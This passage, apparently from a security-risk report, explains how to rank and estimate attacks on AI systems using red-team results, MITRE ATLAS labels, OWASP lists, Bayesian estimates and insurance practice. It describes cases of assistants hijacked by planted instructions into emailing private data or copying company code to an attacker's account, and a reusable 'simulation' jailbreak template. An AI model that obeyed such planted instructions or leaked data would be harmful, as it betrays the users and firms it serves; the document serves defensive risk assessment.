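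Mandiant found a similar mixture of new and old flaws in its work for clients in 2025. One organisation's leaders worried about model theft and poisoned training data, but their application only sent requests to an outside company's model, so there was no model to steal or training data to poison. In a different assessment, a faulty permission check let testers plant an instruction in another user's profile, which made the AI agent email private data to the testers every time that user logged in. The email company fears this outcome, but screening incoming mail would not have prevented it.

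Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from a later Mandiant report in 2026. Testers targeted an internal assistant that managed a company's code and the systems for releasing it. They told the assistant it was part of an authorised security test and gave it access to an outside account they controlled on GitHub, a site for storing code. The assistant copied sensitive private code to that account.

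Their story was true, but the assistant apparently had no way to check it, and a criminal could tell the same one. The company restricted where the assistant could send data, but the approved list included GitHub, where anyone can open an account. The email company is considering a similar restriction, and this case suggests that it should approve particular recipients and accounts rather than whole services.

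The case is weaker evidence about outsiders, because the testers could already talk to an internal assistant that an outsider would first have to reach. An employee or an intruder with a stolen login would be in much the same position as the testers.

### Success per attempt and repeated attempts

Exercises and competitions estimate a conditional success rate, which is how often an attack succeeds when somebody attempts it. Suppose the email company's testers send 40 hostile emails and two get the assistant to hand over the dummy contract. The estimate is 5%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%.

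The result doesn't measure how many such emails criminals will send. The testers sent 40 because the company paid them to. If no criminal ever tries, even an assistant that fails 5% of the time will suffer no attacks. Estimating the yearly risk also requires knowing how often criminals will try, which has to come from other evidence.

But an attacker who does try can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

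$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 5%, each attempt fails 95% of the time. Twenty attempts all fail with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one works. The table applies the formula to this example and to the lowest and highest rates in the 2026 competition.

| Chance per attempt | After 20 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |
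| 8.5% | 83% | Over 99.9% |

Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, so a low rate per attempt is not very reassuring by itself.

#### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula is only a rough guide, because the outcome of one attempt often helps predict the next. This happens partly because some targets are harder than others. Suppose half of all assistants ignore every planted instruction and the other half obey 10% of them. The average rate is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 20 emails to a randomly chosen assistant succeeds is 44% instead of 64%. For a given average, differences between targets always lower the chance that at least one of several attempts on the same target succeeds.

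Dziemian and colleagues' results suggest that some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario if contestants had spread their effort evenly. With that even spread and an independent 0.5% chance of success per attempt, contestants should have beaten the model in about 30 scenarios, but they beat it in 13. Contestants chose their own scenarios, so uneven effort explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

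Some attempts are also near-copies of others. One person used the same template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, in 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. A defence that recognises the template could stop every attack that uses it.

Even an exact copy of an attack doesn't always get the same result. When the organisers reran successful attacks against the same models, some failed. A criminal whose email fails may therefore succeed by sending it again.

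Attackers can learn from failure, which raises their chances of success. Attacks on several models in the competition began to succeed faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because contestants had found a good method and reused it. Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. Suppose an attacker sends 20 emails, each with a 5% chance of success. If each failed email has a 10% chance of alerting the security team, and the team then blocks the attacker for good, the attacker's overall chance of success drops from 64% to about 33%. If somebody reads the alerts, monitoring can roughly halve the attacker's chance of success without making the model any harder to fool.

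### From an exercise to a real attack

When 5% of attacks succeed in a red-team exercise, criminals' success rate could be higher or lower, depending on how the exercise differed from a real attack.

Exercises tend to overstate the danger when testers know more than an outsider could. Contestants in the 2026 competition saw the whole conversation before writing their attack, knew the exact action they had to trigger and could see which tools the agent had used. A criminal writing to the email company would have to guess most of this. Competitions also leave out a firm's other defences, such as filters on incoming messages or staff who notice that the assistant has emailed a stranger.

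Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. This is reasonable given what the contestants knew, but not given their skill. The rates are averages over all contestants, including beginners, while a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert with less information might still do better than the average contestant. The rates also leave out attackers who adapt to the agent's replies over a longer exchange.

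Exercises tend to understate the danger when testers have limited time or must obey the law. The Bank of England acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and ignore limits that testers must respect. A criminal can threaten an employee or break into a supplier that never agreed to a test. The rewards also differ. In the 2026 contest, 464 people competed for $40,000, which is less than a successful extortionist could make from one victim.

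A narrow scope has a similar effect. If the email company asks its testers only to send hostile emails, they won't find a malicious software package or a faulty permission check. A good result would then be evidence about only one route into the system, but the company could easily mistake it for evidence about all of them. CBEST tests leave out physical attacks and attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic, and the Bank of England encourages firms to explore these separately.

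#### Repairs and updates

Once the company starts fixing what the testers found, the success rate they measured overstates the danger from those attacks. But a repair may block only the wording the testers used, in which case a clean retest with the same attacks would understate what a new attacker could do. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair. The later rounds are most useful if the testers know about the repair and try to get around it.

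A CBEST test may follow an attack route that no longer exists. If the intelligence company finds a serious weakness before testing begins, the firm being tested may fix it straight away. The testers can then act as if it were still open, so that the early discovery doesn't put them at a disadvantage. This is a fair way to test the later defences.

Model updates have an even larger effect. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against the older models and a newer one, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor. The newer model may be much more secure, but contestants had developed the attacks against other models and could not adapt them to this one. The paper cites earlier work in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Stored attacks are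 therefore most likely to understate the danger just after an update, when a company is most likely to run them.

Banks can wait years between threat-led tests. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires certain financial firms to run them at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow, and the ECB gives three years as the usual interval for TIBER-EU because the tests are expensive. A supplier may replace the model behind an AI assistant several times in that period. The email company would do better to run cheap automated tests after every update, and pay experts to retest the assistant whenever it gets a new tool or access to more data.

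## Ranking attack techniques by strength of evidence

A security team that has collected incident records, intelligence reports, attack papers and test results still has to decide which attacks to deal with first. The simplest method is to rank techniques by the strength of the evidence for them. Attacks that criminals have used rank highest, followed by those that only a red team has carried out, then those that have worked only in research. The team doesn't have to estimate anything, because each technique's rank depends on whether a certain kind of evidence exists.

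### The three ATLAS labels

Since September 2025, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has had a "technique maturity" field that labels attack techniques by strength of evidence. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and Realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident against an AI system.

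The totals below come from counting the labels in the July 2026 release. A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. For example, indirect prompt injection is a sub-technique of prompt injection.

| Label | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realized | 45 | 23 | 68 | 38% |
| Demonstrated | 51 | 41 | 92 | 52% |
| Feasible | 5 | 13 | 18 | 10% |
| All | 101 | 77 | 178 | 100% |

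The catalogue has 68 Realized entries but only 18 case studies of incidents, because an attacker takes many steps in a single incident and each step can have its own entry. MITRE tags 22 of the 68 as belonging only to ordinary business computing, including phishing, logging in with somebody else's account and searching a machine for stored passwords. Saying that attackers have already used 68 techniques "against AI" would be true by MITRE's definition but misleading.

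The Feasible group is small partly because one entry can cover hundreds of papers. For example, a single sub-technique, white-box optimisation, covers all the research on computing gradients with full knowledge of a model. It is rated Demonstrated, as are the two sub-techniques for optimising an input without that knowledge. The sub-technique for altering an input by hand, through trial and error, is rated Realized. These ratings fit the view of Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers prefer crude methods. However, the two sources are not fully independent, because MITRE's incidents include altered phishing pages like the ones in their study.

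#### How a technique moves up

A technique should move up when better evidence appears. If a university group publishes an attack, a security firm then makes it work on a commercial product, and a criminal later uses it on a victim, the technique passes through all three levels. Cunningham and Dotter say that outsiders can propose techniques and case studies, and they describe a filter for separating emerging threats from mature ones. They don't explain who decides on a label or how much proof it requires. The definitions also leave no obvious way for a technique to move down, since each label means that something has happened at least once.

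MITRE's labels can lag behind the evidence. Its July 2026 release still listed tampering with an AI agent's settings as Demonstrated. Google later reported that two groups had done this to real victims: TeamPCP, which had used DUSTMAKER since April, and the North Korean group that edited settings for Claude Code. A team that reads intelligence reports can raise the technique's rank in its own copy of the list without waiting for MITRE.

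### One firm, three rankings

Strength of evidence is only one possible basis for ranking attack techniques. Suppose 300 developers at a software firm use an AI coding assistant that can read and write the firm's source code and install software packages. The firm also runs a support chatbot that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and replies to them. Outside suppliers provide the models behind both systems.

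The firm's security team is considering five techniques from ATLAS, and two of them are Realized. One is a malicious package, like torchtriton, that a developer or the assistant might install. The other is model extraction through the chatbot.

Indirect prompt injection is Demonstrated. Here it would take the form of a customer email with planted instructions for the chatbot.

Another Demonstrated technique exploits language models' tendency to recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker asks a model for recommendations, notes the names it invents and publishes malicious packages under those names. When another developer's assistant invents the same name, the developer installs the attacker's code. According to MITRE, different models have invented the same names, so one malicious package could affect users of several assistants.

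The fifth technique is rated Feasible. An attacker plants instructions that make an AI agent do expensive, pointless work that the victim pays for, such as summarising the same text 1,000 times.

The team can also rank these techniques by exposure (how easily an attacker could use them to reach the firm's systems) and by damage (how much harm a successful attack could plausibly do). An equals sign marks a tie.

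| Technique | Maturity | Exposure | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package | 1= | 3 | 1= |
| Model extraction | 1= | 5 | 5 |
| Planted instructions in a customer email | 3= | 1= | 3 |
| Package under an invented name | 3= | 4 | 1= |
| Planted instructions that run up costs | 5 | 1= | 4 |

Anyone with an email address can try either of the attacks on the chatbot, so these rank first for exposure. Malicious packages come next because 300 developers install a lot of software, but the attacker has to get a package into something they use. An invented package name is harder to exploit because the assistant has to make up the same name that the attacker registered. Both kinds of package rank first for damage because their code runs on a developer's machine, where it can steal source code and passwords or alter a product before the firm ships it. A hijacked chatbot could give away customers'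 account details, which is serious but more limited.

The rankings differ most on model extraction. It is well attested, because outsiders have copied commercial models at scale. But the firm has no model of its own, so copying the chatbot's model would mainly harm the supplier. The attack that runs up costs ranks last for maturity but ties for first in exposure. If the team worked down the ATLAS labels in order, it would spend money protecting the supplier's model before it looked at its customers' emails.

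#### Combining the three orders

Adding up the ranks would be a mistake because ranks don't show the size of the gaps between them. In the damage column, the loss of customers' account details is one place above a large bill, which is one place above almost no loss to the firm. The first gap could be worth far more money than the second.

A better method is to first use exposure to remove techniques that can't hurt the firm, which eliminates model extraction. The team can then rank the rest by damage and use maturity to break ties. This puts malicious packages first, followed by packages under invented names, planted instructions that leak data, and planted instructions that run up costs. This order is reasonable, but it isn't the only one possible. If the chatbot could issue refunds, planted instructions could cost the firm much more, and the team might rank them higher.

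The team will be buying defences, though, and one defence can cover several techniques. If developers and the assistant can install packages only from an approved list, a package name the assistant invents will almost never get through. The list also stops malicious packages that nobody at the firm has approved. It doesn't stop a malicious release of an approved package, as in the LiteLLM case, so the firm should also pin exact versions. A spending limit on the chatbot protects against the lowest-ranked technique, but it may take only an afternoon to set up, so the firm shouldn't put it off because of the ranking.

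### Hard cases for the labels

MITRE gives the same label, Realized, to an attack that happened once, years ago, and to one that happens every day. Poisoning of training data is Realized, and the two cases among MITRE's incidents are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, from 2016, and the misleading ransomware samples. Many current systems don't learn from the public as the systems in those cases did. Logging in with a stolen account is also Realized, and criminals do that constantly. MITRE's data has no field for the date of the last known use, the number of victims or the amount of damage. Each entry has a modification date, but most entries share the same one, 27 May 2026, so it evidently reflects an edit to the catalogue rather than a new attack.

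Letting labels expire after a few years would throw away useful information. An old attack still proves that the technique can work outside a laboratory and that somebody once thought it worth trying. Age mainly weakens the evidence that attackers want to use the technique now. The team can account for this by adding columns to its own list for the last known use and the number of unrelated attackers. Tampering with an agent's settings would rank high on both measures.

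Some techniques may stay ranked as Feasible however often attackers use them. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, for example by querying the model about the record and checking how confident its predictions are. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. If a hospital had trained a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, a confident prediction about someone's record could reveal that they had the disease. The queries look like ordinary use and nothing goes missing, so the hospital would probably never find out. A lack of known cases is therefore almost no evidence that attackers aren't using the technique.

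An attack that runs up the victim's costs is also labeled Feasible, but it leaves a large bill. If criminals used it widely, some victims would probably have complained by now, even if others blamed a software fault. The label is therefore more reassuring for this attack than for membership inference. To interpret a low label, the team has to ask who would have noticed the attack.

The software firm may also find that a Realized technique was used only against a product it doesn't run. One ATLAS entry covers tools for AI agents that do their normal job while hidden code does something else. Its only source is a report on the fake Postmark connector. The firm has never used Postmark, but it shouldn't ignore the entry if its coding assistant uses any connectors, because an attacker could do the same thing with another one. A more obedient or better-trained model wouldn't help. MITRE explains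 that the hidden code does the harm when somebody uses the tool, without the model having to follow a malicious instruction. Installed copies may remain harmful after the index removes the package.

By contrast, the face-recognition fraud at the Shanghai tax office has little bearing on the firm, which doesn't use face recognition. An attack is relevant to the firm if it depended on something that the firm's own systems share.

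A team that reads only the technique headings will also overestimate the evidence for some of the attacks it faces, because in the July 2026 release every technique has a label at least as high as any of its sub-techniques. For example, prompt injection and its direct form are both labelled Realized, but the indirect form, which threatens the support chatbot, is only Demonstrated.

Finally, a technique counts as Realized if an attacker has used it, even if the attack failed. For example, destroying data through an AI agent's tools is classified as Realized, and the incident that seems to fit is the malicious code in the Amazon Q extension, which never ran. That incident is good evidence of what an attacker wanted to do, but not of how often the technique works.

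### The objection that labels record publicity

A critic could accept these definitions and still object that the labels measure publicity. A technique becomes Realized only after somebody detects an attack, publishes an account of it and gets it into MITRE's catalogue. Techniques that are easy to notice, or that interest security companies, will be labelled Realized first.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose attackers use one technique 1,000 times, and each use independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming public. The formula for at least one success in repeated attempts gives that technique about a 39% chance of earning a Realized label. If they use another technique twice, and each use independently has a 90% chance of becoming public, that technique has a 99% chance of earning the same label, although it is used 500 times less often.

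Some of the labels support the critic. MITRE has separate entries for extracting a system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model) and discovering one. The two techniques are nearly the same, but extraction is labelled Feasible and discovery Demonstrated. Searching preprints (papers posted before peer review) to learn about a target's AI is Demonstrated, while searching published journals for the same purpose is only Feasible, even though attackers can clearly read journals. The most likely explanation is that the labels depend on which steps appear in MITRE's case studies, so an entry may be Feasible simply because no case study mentions it.

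Phishing with faked voices or video is a more serious example. MITRE labels it Feasible, but the entry cites a scam that reportedly cost the engineering company Arup $25 million. That the scammers deceived a person rather than an AI system can't fully explain the label, because ordinary phishing also deceives people and MITRE labels it Realized.

The usual reply to the critic is that an honest ranking is better than an invented number. The software firm can check that an attacker has used malicious packages by reading about torchtriton, but it can't check a consultant's made-up figure of a 7% chance that it will install one this year. An invented number can also do more harm than a label, because people multiply it by other numbers and forget where it came from.

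This is a good reason to reject made-up numbers, but it doesn't make the order a ranking of risk. A manager who reads "Realized" as "common" and "Feasible" as "rare" will be misled much as they would be by the 7%, and the labels carry the added authority of a respected catalogue. The order also can't be used to decide how much the firm should spend. The ranks would be the same whether malicious packages deserved twice as much money as planted instructions or 50 times as much.

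A Realized label is strong evidence that at least one attacker was willing to use a technique, but a lower label is only weak evidence that attackers are not using it, especially if victims would be unlikely to notice. A recent upgrade to a technique's label also deserves attention. It may mean that attackers have started using something that only red teams had used before, though it may also mean that MITRE has only now recorded an old case.

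### What the OWASP lists rest on

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, relied mainly on expert judgement to rank the risks in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. Contributors, many of them security practitioners, proposed risks and voted on which mattered most. The list puts prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and supply-chain weaknesses third.

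For the software firm, OWASP's ranking reverses part of the ATLAS order. Malicious packages have a higher maturity label in ATLAS than planted instructions in email, but OWASP's voters ranked prompt injection above supply chain risks. The two orders are compatible because the voters judged how serious each risk is for a typical application, while MITRE labels techniques by whether anyone has used them.

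Practitioners who vote on a ranking may know of attacks that their clients never made public, and they can consider damage as well as evidence. But they also read headlines and research papers, so their votes may partly reflect publicity. Votes are also harder to check than labels. The firm can look up the incident behind a technique labelled Realized, but it can't find out whether voters ranked prompt injection first because they had seen real attacks, expected severe damage or heard everyone talking about it that year.

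OWASP's older and better-known list, for web applications, has a firmer basis. Companies that test software send OWASP data on how many applications had each kind of weakness, and OWASP uses these data to choose eight of the ten entries. It chooses the other two from a survey of practitioners, because test data are slow to reflect new problems. Similar data for AI applications would help the software firm judge its exposure, but they wouldn't show what attackers do, since a weakness can be common without anyone exploiting it.

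ATLAS and the OWASP lists also overlap in their sources. MITRE's ATLAS entry on queries that consume excessive computing power cites only two works, and one is OWASP's 2025 list for language models, which has its own entry on excessive consumption. If the software firm finds runaway costs listed in both, it shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

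## Estimating the probability of an attack from mixed evidence

A ranking can't tell the software firm how much to spend on a technique, so its security team also needs to estimate how often attacks will succeed. For planted instructions in customers' emails, the estimate has two factors:

$$\text{successful attacks a year} = \text{attempt rate} \times \text{conditional success rate}$$

The attempt rate is the number of times a year that somebody emails the support chatbot an instruction meant to hijack it. The conditional success rate is the share of those attempts that make the chatbot give away another customer's account details. If attackers try once every two years and one attempt in ten works, the firm should expect one successful attack every 20 years on average.

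Red-team exercises are the best evidence for the success rate, and published attacks help when the researchers used a similar system. Neither is enough to estimate the attempt rate, because testers and researchers don't attack for the reasons that criminals do. Estimating that rate requires evidence from people who can observe real attackers, such as peers who check their logs, incident responders and defenders who run decoys. A paper that makes an attack much easier is still a reason to expect more attempts, but not a basis for estimating how many more.

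### A worked estimate for the support chatbot

The firm's team has no record of attempts on its own chatbot, so it starts from older kinds of attack that resemble this one. (All figures in this example are hypothetical.) One candidate is the hostile text that automated programs enter into every web form they find, which a firm might receive thousands of times a year. Another is an attack written by hand for one company's customer portal. The team picks the second because that attacker, like the chatbot's, has to write something for a particular system, needs no special access and wants customers' details. Suppose similar firms have recorded about one such attack every two years.

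The first candidate would have given a starting figure thousands of times higher. It would be the better comparison if criminals began sending the same planted instruction to every support address they could find. The team should therefore write down the reasons for its choice.

The team isn't sure of the rate, so it needs a spread of possible values, and a gamma distribution is a convenient way to represent one. Gamma($a$, $b$) has a mean of $a/b$ and carries about as much weight as having seen $a$ attempts in $b$ organisation-years (an organisation-year is one organisation running its system for a year). The team's starting belief, or prior, is Gamma(1, 2), which has a mean of 0.5 attempts a year but still leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is above 1.5.

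Next come the reports from peers. Suppose six other firms have run similar chatbots for two years each and noticed three attempts between them, which is 3 in 12 organisation-years. If attempts arrive independently at a steady rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing $k$ of them in $t$ organisation-years is proportional to $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying this by the prior gives

$$\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda} \times \lambda^{k}e^{-\lambda t} = \lambda^{(a+k)-1}e^{-(b+t)\lambda}$$

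The right-hand side is another gamma distribution, so the team only has to add the new attempts to $a$ and the new organisation-years to $b$. The result is Gamma(4, 14), with a mean of 0.29 attempts a year and a 90% chance that the rate is between 0.10 and 0.55. The peers' figures alone would give 0.25, and the prior raises the estimate slightly. If any of these peers are firms whose portal attacks went into the prior, the team must be sure that it isn't counting the same events twice.

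For the success rate, the firm's testers send 20 hostile emails and two work. The team uses a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. After $s$ successes in $n$ tries, the mean is then

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{3}{22} \approx 0.14$$

This is a little above the 10% the testers observed, because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the results. The 90% range runs from 4% to 27%.

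Multiplying the two means gives about 0.04 successful attacks a year, or about one every 26 years. Carrying both uncertainties through the multiplication gives a 90% range of about 0.007 to 0.10, or from once in 140 years to once a decade. This range covers only the uncertainty from small samples. It depends on the assumptions that the peers notice every attempt and that criminals succeed as often as the testers.

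### Which assumption moves the answer most

Suppose the peers notice only half of the attempts. Their 12 organisation-years are then equivalent to six with perfect detection, so the team adds 6 to $b$ instead of 12. The result is Gamma(4, 8), which has a mean of 0.5. The estimate of successful attacks rises to about 0.07 a year. This estimate doesn't quite double because the prior stays the same.

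The team can vary the other assumptions in the same way, one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.039 |
| Prior worth one attempt in 20 organisation-years instead of two | 0.017 |
| Testers succeed once in 20 tries | 0.026 |
| Testers succeed four times in 20 tries | 0.065 |
| Peers notice half of the attempts | 0.068 |
| Peers notice one attempt in ten | 0.17 |
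| Each attacker sends 20 emails | 0.25 |

The last row has the largest effect. It reflects a mismatch of units, because testers count emails, while a peer who catches someone sending 20 hostile emails may well report one attempt. If the success rate per email averages 14%, with the uncertainty described above, an attacker who sends 20 has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. That figure is probably too high, since repeated attempts aren't independent. The team can settle most of the question by asking the peers what they counted.

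Detection matters next most, and it is harder to settle because the firm can only guess how many attempts its peers miss. The prior matters less than people often expect. Even a prior with a mean of five attempts a year and the weight of a single attempt would raise the final estimate only to 0.045, because the peers' 12 organisation-years outweigh it.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that they are unrelated. Suppose half of all firms have weak chatbots, which attackers try to hijack 0.5 times a year with a 25% success rate, and the other half have strong ones, which they try to hijack 0.08 times a year with a 2% success rate. The average attempt rate is 0.29 and the average success rate is 13.5%, so the product is again about 0.04. The true average is 0.063 successful attacks per firm per year, because attackers more often target the firms where they are more likely to succeed. *How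 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) mentions the neglect of such links among earlier criticisms of formulas like this one. If word spreads among criminals about which chatbots are easy to hijack, a firm with a weak one should expect more attempts than its peers report.

### Asking experts

When peers have no records to share, the team can ask people who know the field, using structured expert elicitation to limit the influence of whoever speaks first or most confidently. Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They then compare their reasons, and often find they were answering different questions, for example because one had counted automated emails and another hadn't. Afterwards everyone revises their answers in private, and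 the organiser combines them.

The organiser can also score the experts on questions with known answers, such as how many malicious packages an index removed in a given month. If an expert gives ten ranges, each with 90% confidence, about nine should contain the true value. An expert with only four that do is overconfident and should get less weight. This check is useful, but someone who estimates malicious packages well may not estimate attempts on chatbots well.

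Narrow questions also help. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts considered a gang that uses AI to send targeted phishing emails to a large company. They estimated the chance of success at a single step, assuming the gang could already use the AI model's abilities. They did not have to estimate the separate probability that the gang could get that access.

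#### A published model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used elicitation on a larger scale. Its nine models concern attackers who use AI as a tool, but the same structure would suit attacks on AI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The product of the first two factors is the attempt rate. The probability of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete every stage, such as getting into the network and then moving through it.

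The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the models, that of a ransomware attack on a small business. Each expert gave about 50 estimates, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, then joined an online workshop run by experienced forecasters and answered again. To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. Taking all the factors from the same person keeps each set of beliefs consistent.

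The experts disagreed much more about quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a count has no upper limit. A few very high values also pulled the mean total risk above the range that held the middle half of the results. A firm with results like these should look at the median and the range as well as the mean. It should also expect the widest disagreement about attempts, where it has the least data.

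Murray and colleagues had a language model play five invented experts to supply estimates for the other eight risk models. On the ransomware model, where they could compare its estimates with those of human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were as much as 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total risk could be more than ten times the language model's, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

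The researchers tested whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's, as a person who takes disagreement seriously might. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some did this far more than others. The researchers did not score the experts on questions with known answers, and they acknowledge that the whole group could be wrong. They advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

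### How insurers manage without loss data

Insurers have a strong incentive to estimate these rates well, because they lose money when they price too low. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026) reports that they have little claims history for AI and find the risks hard to price. Their record-keeping adds to the difficulty. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer Allianz found confirmed AI losses to be still fairly low, but that many are recorded under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and most insurers have no system for tracking them.

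Public incident databases are a poor guide to the probability of an attack. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that 599 of the 713 generative AI incidents RAND researchers examined were about misinformation and deepfakes, which are mostly irrelevant to the price of insuring a chatbot against hijacking. Growth rates from such databases are also a poor guide. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study in which Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen found that recorded cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Eling warns that these figures also reflect changes in reporting and in the use of AI, so insurers should not treat them as estimates of losses.

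RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) lists insurers' responses as exclusions, added clauses, explicit cover and, most commonly, silence. A silent policy neither includes nor excludes AI, so a customer may find out what it covers only after a loss. Some insurers explicitly cover attacks on AI. AXA XL offers cover for poisoned training data to firms that build their own AI applications, and Coalition covers AI-related security failures.

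Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, while general liability insurers are moving towards exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed across 49 US states by mid-2026. A filing only gives an insurer the option of using an exclusion, so the number of customers who have lost cover is unknown. The software firm would probably look to its cyber policy after a chatbot attack, but it should check the limit on AI claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, and that some policies exclude AI failures that affect many customers at once.

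Low limits let an insurer cap its losses without knowing how often attacks will happen. Insurers can also test the product, and Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that they often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a model is to make errors. Such tests can help estimate something like the conditional success rate, but not the attempt rate. The firm therefore shouldn't treat its premium as a professional forecast of attacks. The price also depends on the limit, the exclusions and any margin the insurer adds for uncertainty.

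Scenarios are another way to work without a rate. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes a grid in which CyberCube, a company that models risk for insurers, set six families of AI events against 11 types of policy. CyberCube left the grid blank so that each insurer could mark which events its own policies would cover, which doesn't require estimating how likely the events are. Eling also recommends scenario-based pricing, along with narrow cover and conservative limits.

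### The dispute over numerical estimates

Terrorism analysts have long disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to deliberate attacks. In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the practice, arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, so a probability of terrorism is no different in kind from a probability of mechanical failure. A National Research Council committee had objected that such probabilities are problematic because terrorists adapt to defences.

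#### The case for explicit numbers

People who refuse to give a number still have to decide how much to spend. If the software firm calls planted instructions a "medium" risk and budgets $5,000 to defend against them, it has made a judgement about likelihood without stating it. *Danger Zone*, a review of methods for assessing terrorism risk, likewise describes a qualitative assessment as an informed prior, and concludes that analysts should state the prior and update it as evidence arrives.

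Stating the number also helps people see what they disagree about. Two team members might argue for an hour over whether the risk is medium or high. If one has estimated 0.04 and the other 0.25, they can compare the steps behind their estimates and may discover that one was counting emails and the other attackers. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing estimates they don't fully trust.

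Numerical estimates are also easier to correct than ratings such as "medium", which a team might well leave unchanged when new evidence arrives. If the peers report ten attempts in their next 12 organisation-years, the estimate of the attempt rate becomes Gamma(14, 26), and its mean rises from 0.29 to 0.54 attempts per organisation-year.

#### The case that attackers adapt

Brown and Cox argue that an attacker's choices, unlike an earthquake, can depend on the defender's analysis. They imagine a defender who ranks five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker skips the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. The ranking therefore leads the attacker to use the third, which makes the ranking wrong.

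*Danger Zone* replies that the argument assumes the attacker knows how the defender assigned the probabilities, and that it would lead analysts to calculate no probabilities at all. The first point is a reasonable answer to the example of the five attacks, since most firms keep their risk estimates private. However, Brown and Cox also give an example in which the defender's analysis stays secret.

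In this example, an attacker can choose between two plans. Both sides believe that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded against no defense. The defender can protect heavily against B, which cuts the deaths from a successful B to 100,000, or protect lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. In an ordinary analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect only against B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. The expected deaths in this example are as follows.

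| What the attacker can find out first | Defend only B | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, the attacker switches to A, which is undefended, whenever it turns out that B cannot work. In the third, the attacker uses A whenever it will work and otherwise tries B if that will work. The defender's probabilities were accurate given what the defender knew, but they led to the wrong defence because the attacker later learned more.

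Attackers of AI systems can often do this kind of research easily. Someone who wants to hijack the support chatbot can open two customer accounts and try to make the chatbot reveal one account's details to the other. Once an email works, they can use it on real victims. The firm's testers correctly measured a success rate of about one in ten, but an attacker who has rehearsed might succeed nearly every time. If so, the estimate of 0.04 successful attacks a year is several times too low.

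Attempt rates can change just as abruptly. If somebody published a tool that sends planted instructions to thousands of chatbots at once, a record of three attempts in 12 organisation-years would be little help in predicting next year's attempts. On this view, the firm would do better to choose a few plausible attacks, assume that each one happens, and work out what the attacker would reach and which defence would limit the damage. This doesn't require a stable rate, and it lets the team consider attacks that have never happened, whose recorded rate is zero.

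The weakness of scenarios is that they give the firm no stopping point. Anyone can invent another frightening story, and a team with no sense of how likely each is will tend to spend money on the most vivid.

#### Using both

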